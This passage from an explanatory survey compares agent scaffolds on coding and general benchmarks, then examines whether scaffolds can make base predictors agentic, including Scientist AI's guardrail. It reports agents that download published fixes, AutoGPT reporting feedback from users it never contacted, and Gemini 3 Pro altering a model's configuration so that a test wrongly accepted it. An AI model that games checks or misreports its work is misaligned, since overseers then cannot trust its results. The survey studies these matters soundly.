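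Counting changed outcomes can miss a small, steady advantage, because most of the changes cancel out. Liu and Han therefore also ran four of the models on 447 other problems from the benchmark. In eight of the 12 comparisons between two scaffolds, the 90% confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Yet Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

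OpenCode was the exception, and its effect depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard problems over two runs, but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

A single run can easily suggest a difference between scaffolds that isn't there. In the first run on the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. When Liu and Han combined the runs, the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. They calculate that a comparison on 45 problems detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one on 445 problems detects a difference of about 5 points in 80% of cases.

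Very small tests are even noisier. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points, but the test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks. Rerunning another combination of model and scaffold unchanged moved its score by two tasks.

The same caution applies to claims that different scaffolds solve different problems. *Pairing Matters* (2026) ran three coding models in six scaffolds. Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one scaffold but only five in all six, while GLM-4.7-F solved 62 in at least one and 15 in all six. This suggests that GLM-4.7-F is more consistent, but six reruns in one scaffold would also together solve more tasks than any single run.

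### The companies' own scaffolds on private tasks

Liu and Han's tasks are public, so their solutions may be in the models' training data. Arjmandi used private tasks and recent programming-contest problems to reduce that risk, and tested whether a model does better in its own maker's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. Both also ran in deepagents, an open-source scaffold that works with models from any company. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted the same 80 tasks twice.

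| Model | Maker's scaffold | deepagents | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, which agrees with METR's test of Claude Code and Codex, but the intervals are too wide to show that the scaffolds are equally good. The tasks were also not a random sample, because Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 on which the two companies' agents had different results in a trial run. Those tasks made up 30% of the test but only 9% of the original pool of 256.

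The average for Opus 4.8 may combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks from private code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, these give the overall difference of −1.25. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance (permutation test, p = 0.003), but Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, since it solved every contest problem in both scaffolds.

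### Where the large gaps come from

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the largest controlled gap between scaffolds on a general benchmark. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA's everyday questions, with three attempts per question. The first scaffold was ordinary ReAct. In the second, a planner divided the task, an actor carried out the parts and a rater reviewed progress. The third wrote a complete plan before using any tool. The table gives the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold.

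| Model | Level 1, service errors left out | Level 2, service errors left out | Level 2, service errors counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 scored 84% in the scaffold with a rater and 56% in ReAct, a gap of 28 points. The gap halves if failed service requests count as wrong answers. These failures happened when Anthropic's service returned an error code for a web page that the client software could not read, and they mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. Counting them as wrong lowers the scaffolds' scores for a fault in the service, while excluding them removes attempts that needed to fetch web pages and may leave easier ones.

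Unequal tools are a bigger problem. ReAct had a web browser but no search tool or text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, which included a search tool and a text editor but no browser. Opus 4.7 did about equally well in both planning scaffolds, so almost all of its gap is between scaffolds with different tools, and the experiment can't show how much of that gap came from planning. Planning clearly affected the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, which scored 22.6% at Level 1 when it had to write a complete plan first, well below its scores in both other scaffolds. Starace also turned off extended reasoning for every model, which may have made the scaffold's structure matter more than usual.

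In Claw-SWE-bench, a study that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% once it had a complete connection to the benchmark. With one fixed model, the five scaffolds' scores differed by at most 27.4 points, so completing the connection made about twice as much difference as the choice of scaffold.

On the medical tasks, the scaffolds differed mostly in how often the agent gave an answer. GPT-OSS-120B answered 36% of the patient-history questions correctly in a scaffold called ZeroClaw and 80% in Claude Code. For each of five models on two kinds of task, Wang and colleagues also compared scores on only the questions that the model had answered in every scaffold. In eight of these ten cases, the scores differed by only 2 to 6 points between scaffolds, while the share of attempts that ended with an answer differed by up to 54 points. In ZeroClaw, for example, one Qwen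 model reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations.

OpenCode probably does worse with Qwen3.8-27B for a similar reason. When a reply reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected problems from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, although that gain could be due to chance.

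*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows how one incompatible pairing of model and scaffold can dominate a study's results. It tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office, software and data tasks, with partial credit for finished parts. For nine models, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose, another open-source scaffold. Each combination ran only once, so chance may explain part of the smaller gaps.

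Yao and colleagues also tested whether choosing a scaffold for each model improves results. They chose the scaffolds using one set of tasks and measured the results on others. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points. A suitable scaffold therefore seems to help more with finishing every part of a task than with doing most of it.

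Coding comparisons tend to find smaller gaps, probably because a shell is enough for most repairs and every serious coding scaffold has one. Other kinds of work may require image, search or browser tools that only some scaffolds provide. On 26 tasks with images and other media, for example, Kimi K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw. But scaffolds can also be interchangeable on tasks other than software repair. Liu and Han found differences of at most 2 points on 400 spreadsheet tasks. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

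Scaffolds that otherwise perform alike can also perform differently under tight limits. Lewis's context handling helped a lot in a very small context window but made little difference on the same benchmark in a large one.

### Similar scores at different prices

Two scaffolds with the same success rate can differ greatly in cost. The table gives Liu and Han's average cost per attempt on the 45 hard problems, from the first run of each combination.

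| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.81 yuan | 0.97 yuan | 0.56 yuan | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview | 2.86 yuan | 4.13 yuan | 2.41 yuan | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.98 yuan | 1.02 yuan | 0.66 yuan | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, the ratio was 4.0 in a second run. Over both runs, the model succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that chance could explain.

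A scaffold with shorter instructions can use more input tokens overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Each step added about 1,000 tokens to the history in mini-SWE-agent and 1,300 in Claude Code. If the whole history is resent at every step without compaction, these figures imply about 10.3 million input tokens per attempt in mini-SWE-agent and 8.7 million in Claude Code, even though Claude Code's instructions are about 20 times as long.

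In other studies too, more expensive scaffolds often performed no better. Yao and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot scaffold cost 2.97 times as much as OpenClaw but earned full credit on fewer tasks. Shi and colleagues ran Kimi K2.6 on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks. It solved 6.1% for $191 in Claude Code and 8.5% for $33 in Terminus-2, though poor caching by the service that ran the model may have inflated the Claude Code cost.

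Gundlach, Brown and colleagues make the strongest claim for the importance of scaffolds. They analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes both accuracy and cost, and found cases in which a different scaffold achieved the same accuracy at about one-hundredth of the cost. The benchmark and the price of a run alone explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy, after an adjustment for the number of variables. Adding the scaffold improved the explanation more than adding the model did.

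This doesn't contradict Harbor's result, because Gundlach and colleagues compared accuracy at a given price, while Harbor's equation leaves price out. Stronger models usually cost more, so accounting for price removes part of the difference between models. Gundlach and colleagues' result also depends on their baseline. They mostly compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a general scaffold that performs every action by writing Python code. They point out that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted and would have looked even better against a weaker baseline.

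Most of those scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues tried to avoid this by accounting for the benchmark first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found the same weakness in its own analysis of leaderboard data. Its estimate of the scaffold effect was among those that changed most when combinations of benchmark and scaffold were left out one at a time.

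### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

Several results suggest that stronger models are less affected by the choice of scaffold. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B. In Starace's results, the gap between scaffolds at Level 1 shrinks from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in Liu and Han's study, solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hard problems in every run with each of the three scaffolds.

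However, the pattern in *Harness-Bench* depends heavily on two scaffolds, Goose and Nanobot. The two weakest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did much worse in these than in the others. Among the other five scaffolds, Gemma's scores differed by only 0.8 points, less than the 3.3 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model. Weaker models may therefore be more likely to fail in an unsuitable scaffold but no more sensitive to the choice among suitable ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of tasks with full credit, a stricter measure, still differed by 9.1 points between scaffolds.

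The main evidence against shrinking gaps between scaffolds comes from harder tasks. At Level 2, Starace found gaps of 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, though the scaffolds' unequal tools affect these figures. On Harbor-Index, the strongest models improved the most when another scaffold replaced Terminus-2.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Other scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
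| GPT-5.5 | 19.5% | 28.0% (Codex) | +8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9% | 20.7% (Claude Code) | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% | 13.4% (Gemini CLI) | +2.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 9.8% | 8.5% (Claude Code) | −1.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.5% | 6.1% (Claude Code) | −2.4 |

GPT-5.5's gain is seven tasks in a single run. The comparison also doesn't separate strength from how well each model fits its scaffold, because only the top three models ran in their own makers' scaffolds. Claude Code may suit GLM and Kimi less well than it suits Claude.

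Some of the disagreement could come from measuring gaps in percentage points. Suppose a better scaffold always doubles the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). It would raise a model's score from 5% to about 10%, from 50% to 67%, or from 95% to 97%. As models improve, the scaffold would appear to matter more on a hard benchmark and less on an easy one, even with the same effect on the odds. This fits the growing gains on Harbor-Index and the shrinking gaps at GAIA's easier level. To settle the question, researchers would have to run several generations of models in the same competent scaffolds, with equal tools and repeated runs, on tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for any of them.

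### What a score should disclose

Anyone publishing a score should report the exact model and its reasoning setting, the scaffold with its version and tools, and whether the agent had network access. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen agents could use the web, and in 71% of attempts they downloaded the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. When they did, 96% of the attempts they completed passed. Claude models downloaded the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. A reader who didn't know about the web access might have credited the scaffold or the model with repairs that other people had written.

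Testers should also state the limits on time, steps and tokens, and how they scored attempts that reached them. Arjmandi stopped agents after 20 minutes but still graded whatever code they had written, and 22 of the 81 attempts stopped this way passed. If every timeout had counted as a failure, deepagents with Opus 4.8 would have lost 11 of its 80 successes, and Anthropic's own scaffold would have lost none. Anthropic's scaffold, which scored slightly lower, would then have led by more than 5 points. For a similar reason, Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of attempts that end with an answer alongside the score.

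Testers who report costs need to explain how they counted cached tokens, because some companies' software includes them in the number of input tokens and some reports them separately. Arjmandi's first analysis counted them twice for deepagents, and the paper's original version reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold. The corrected estimate is 1.3 to 1.6 times, but 58 runs left no usage record, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3 depending on which scaffold those runs belonged to.

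Anyone who claims that one scaffold beats another should rerun at least one of them, as Liu and Han recommend, and name the model used. A rerun costs no more than the original test and shows how much the score varies when nothing has changed. Testing a second model helps show whether the advantage comes from the scaffold or only from its pairing with the first model, especially if that model was trained to act inside one of the scaffolds.

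## Whether a scaffold alone can make a predictor pursue tasks

Nearly all the models in these comparisons had gone through post-training, so the results don't show what a scaffold would do with a model that only predicts text. The question matters for safety because some researchers hope to build very capable predictors that pursue no goals, and a short program around such a predictor might turn it into an agent.

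### What the loop supplies and what it leaves to the model

In the example of the failing discount test, the scaffold supplied the goal, the persistence, the means to act and the feedback, none of which depends on the model. If the model had output random words, the scaffold would still have put the goal in every prompt and continued the run until it hit a limit, without repairing anything.

The model had to choose a useful command each time, recognise from the output that the price was wrong, and stop once the test passed. A scaffold can do some of this work, for example by rejecting a submission that changes no files, but it can catch only the mistakes its programmer foresaw. The dispute is therefore about whether predicting text teaches a model to do the rest of the work well enough.

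### The case that prediction already contains agency

What people write depends on their beliefs and goals, so a model that infers these can predict the next word better. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and a third believe both, even where they conflict. Each article consists of ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without identifying their authors.

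The network nevertheless learned to keep track of the author. From its internal state partway through an article, a simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, the network produced statements that this type believes 89% of the time. One can write such a model's prediction as a weighted average over possible authors:

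P(next token | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next token | author, text)

A prompt changes how much weight a model gives to the different kinds of writer it can imitate. Andreas cites an experiment with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, and 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered this to below 20%. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions.

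An agent's prompt can similarly lead the model to predict what a competent engineer with a particular task would type next, and the scaffold executes the predicted commands. The goal belongs to the simulated engineer and disappears with the prompt, so the model can pursue a task without having a lasting goal of its own.

Andreas doesn't claim that this is enough for a reliable agent, and acknowledges that the models of 2022 lacked mechanisms for forming long-term memories, solving planning problems, and handling continuous perception and control. Scaffolds have since supplied some of the memory, but Andreas expected agents to need interactive training on top of text-only pretraining.

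### The case that imitation is too unreliable

The weighted average also shows how a long run can go wrong. Suppose the text so far suggests a 90% chance of a careful author, who makes a mistake in 1% of steps, and a 10% chance of a careless one, who makes a mistake in 20%. The model's chance of a mistake is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 2.9%

If the model makes a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the text and raises the probability it gives to a careless author from 10% to 69%. The chance of another mistake at the next step is then about 14%. A good predictor should make this adjustment when reading someone else's work, but the adjustment is harmful when the model is producing the work itself.

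*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) analyses two related faults. In one, the auto-suggestive delusion, the model treats its own guess as evidence. If it guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper, its later predictions treat Maxwell as the author, because people who name a paper's author usually know who wrote it. A scaffold helps only if the model checks, for example by looking up the author, so that the real result enters the text. AutoGPT made no such check when it reported feedback from users it had never contacted.

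Douglas and colleagues call the other fault predictor-policy incoherence, and explain it with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, because most of them then spoil the sequence. For a predictor trained on these players and asked what a winner would do,

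P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

The simulated player therefore opens with a heart two times out of three. If it opens with a diamond, it always chooses two more, because no other continuation wins. It usually avoids this plan, even though it is the best one, because the players in its data would usually have failed to finish it. Overall, it wins with probability 2/3, compared with 3/8 for the random players and 1 for the best strategy.

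A larger model trained on more games by the same players would make the same choice. But retraining the model on its own games helps, because the diamonds in those games lead to wins. Each round doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, so the chance of winning rises from 2/3 to 3/4 and then to 5/6. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to the best strategy in the limit, and confirmed the improvement with small models on simple games.

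This argument is weaker when the data include competent players and the prompt identifies the player as one of them. A predictor prompted to continue an expert's game would open with a diamond without retraining. How far a scaffold can get therefore depends on how much skilled work the training text contains and how well the prompt points to it, and can only be determined by experiment.

### Base models in agent loops

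The early evidence was mixed. PaLM-540B played ALFWorld well when its prompt included two matching examples, but GPT-4's base model succeeded on only about 5% of METR's more open-ended tasks. In October 2026, two groups published tests of newer base models on SWE-bench Verified.

In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) gave six base models only the problem statement, with no earlier steps to continue. They also fine-tuned three of the models with the same data and settings. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

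| Model | Base model | After the same fine-tuning | Developer's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 0.0 | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 0.0 | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.2 | 61.2 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0 | – | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | – | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | – | 80.6 |

Yu and colleagues explain that many base models can't reliably write a valid tool call, so the zeros don't mean that the models couldn't repair code. In another test, they let each base model take over a trained agent's successful run just before the step that first made the tests pass. Given 32 tries per problem, the best base model finished the repair in 83.7% of cases. The trained agent had already done most of the work, but the base models clearly assigned some probability to the right edit.

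Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, adapted the scaffold to base models instead. They presented the run as a document for the model to continue, with headings for thoughts and tags around commands. Each document began with three steps from another model's run, which could point to relevant files but didn't contain the repair. The scaffold also gave one hint if the model submitted without editing anything, and one if it repeated an action.

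With these changes, six base models solved between 4% and 39% of the problems, depending on the model and on which of Qin and colleagues' two adapted scaffolds it used. On a sample of 100 problems, Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% in this format but only 4% when the whole run had to be in JSON. Without the three opening steps, it solved 24%, close to the 20.2% that Yu and colleagues measured. Only 0.07% of the base models' 24,000 runs included an apparent attempt to find the published repair.

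A scaffold alone can get some base models to do useful work, though much less reliably than training can. MiMo-V2.5, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, solved 38% of problems on an average attempt and 59% at least once in eight attempts, but only 16% in all eight. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B solved 56% of problems at least once in eight attempts, more than the 49% that the post-trained version solved in one. Much of what post-training added to this model may therefore have been consistency, although a user of the base version would need a way to recognise the successful attempt.

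The trajectories show where the base models fell short. The next table gives percentages for base and post-trained versions.

| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a valid edit to the source code | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Runs tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Makes a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
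| Explicitly submits its work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Solves the problem | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |

Both base models usually tested their work, but they were only about half as likely as the post-trained versions to respond to a failed test with a valid new edit. They also often failed to submit. This fits the view that imitation works better for single actions than for recovering from errors and stopping. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the post-trained models ran in the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold without the opening steps. The set-up greatly affects the apparent gain from post-training, which is 15 points for Qwen3.5-35B in this table but 49 in Yu and colleagues' results.

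### Agent trajectories in the pretraining data

These tests can't settle whether learning to predict ordinary text is enough, because developers now add agents' trajectories to pretraining data. A model trained on thousands of them has in effect been trained to imitate agents, even if its developer calls it a base model.

Qin and colleagues measured the change in their own 30-billion-weight model. By the end of its second stage of pretraining, which included questions, answers and instructions but no agent trajectories, the model wrote valid tool calls 97% of the time and solved 10.2% of the problems. After the third stage, which added trajectories, it solved 27.3%, and the share of runs that produced a usable code change rose from 36% to 64%. The third stage also lengthened the training texts from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, which would help with long runs, so the trajectories may not account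 for all of the improvement.

The 10.2% is probably the closest available estimate of what a scaffold can get from a recent model without deliberate training on trajectories. The model had still been trained on instruction-following data, and it started from another agent's first three steps. But it was also fairly small and had to work with texts longer than those it was trained on.

Outside researchers usually can't tell what a base model was trained on. Yu and colleagues suspect that exposure to text in an agent's format during training, not better coding ability, explains why Qwen3.5-35B was their only model to score above zero. A fine-tuning experiment by Qin and colleagues fits this explanation. Training on the same 70,000 examples raised the older Qwen3-30B from 7.4% to 19.6%, but Qwen3.5-35B only from 34.2% to 37.5%, perhaps because it had already learned much of what the examples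 taught. Again, only the base models used the adapted scaffold.

A model pretrained on agent data still needs post-training. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) compared a Qwen base model with a version given extra pretraining on agent behaviour. The extra pretraining improved results with each of three fine-tuning datasets, but performance still varied considerably depending on the dataset.

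### A predictor kept non-agentic by design

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system built around a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and does not choose its answers for their effects. Researchers at the nonprofit LawZero and elsewhere develop the safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

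Bengio and colleagues share Andreas's premise that a model trained on human text may imitate human goals, and they see this as a danger. Their design therefore labels most text as a claim by someone. For example, the predictor trains on the record that a certain engineer wrote "the bridge is safe", rather than learning to continue that sentence, and it separately estimates whether the bridge is safe. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Under further assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that coordinates its errors to cause a specified harm.

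This argument concerns goals that might arise inside the predictor. It doesn't rule out using the predictor in an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Their design puts any agency the system needs into a scaffold that people can inspect. An honest predictor can forecast what a capable person would do or what an action would lead to, and a program can act on those forecasts. The robotics project SayCan already worked this way, with a program choosing each action from two models' estimates. Such an agent might still perform badly, because a program that picks the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to pick an action whose value the predictor has overestimated.

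The design's main protection during use is a guardrail, which also belongs to the scaffold. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold:

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ α

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the harm if the system releases the answer, p₀ is the probability if it doesn't, and α is the threshold. An answer that raises the probability from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by about 0.70. The guardrail can restrict customers who reach the predictor only through the developer's service, but someone who holds the weights can run the predictor without the guardrail.

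That person can also fine-tune the predictor. Bengio and colleagues note that training it on its own actions and their effects would bring back the pressure towards goals that their design excludes. Their analysis covers neither this kind of training nor deliberate misuse. Even if the original training was safe, that is little reason to think a copy that someone else has trained further is safe.

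A test that only adds a scaffold gives a lower bound on what a holder of the weights could achieve, since that person can use the same scaffold and train the model as well:

score with the best scaffold ≤ score with the best scaffold and training

Nemotron-3 Super's base model scored 0% in Yu and colleagues' first test, and fine-tuning raised its score to 53.1%. METR's safety margin is meant to cover such gaps, but a margin based on scaffold improvements alone would have been far too small here. The online discussion *run evals on base models too* is about testing base models to uncover abilities that post-training has hidden. A commenter there recommends testing a model trained to perform as well as possible, because base models do poorly on large open-ended tasks even with careful prompting.

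### What training for agency costs

One reply is that fine-tuning takes data, skill and computing power, which many people who could write a scaffold don't have. The known amounts of computing power are modest. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 16.8 billion tokens. Qwen3.5-35B uses about 3 billion of its weights for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per weight used and token, so the total is about

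6 × (3 × 10^9) × (16.8 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^20 operations

Common estimates for training GPT-3.5 are more than 6,000 times as high. A larger model would cost more in proportion to the number of weights it uses. Reinforcement learning adds the cost of generating many complete attempts in working test environments. Yu and colleagues call a full round of post-training for agents expensive.

Data may be a greater obstacle. Yu and colleagues used an internal Nvidia collection that outsiders can't simply copy. But earlier studies got clear gains from a few hundred successful trajectories, and anyone with access to a capable agent can generate more. Data is therefore less of an obstacle for ordinary software tasks than for fields that lack a good agent or automatic test.

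The need for skill is also falling as agents learn to do this work. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can post-train small base models. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own questions and answers to train a 4-billion-weight model for a health benchmark. In another, Gemini 3 Pro trained a model with the wrong chat format, then altered the model's configuration so that the test would wrongly accept it. Such work therefore still needs checking.

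All these figures come from ordinary language models, some of which probably had agent trajectories in their pretraining data. A predictor trained on labelled claims might need much more fine-tuning before it acted well. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method, so how much fine-tuning their kind of predictor would need remains unknown.
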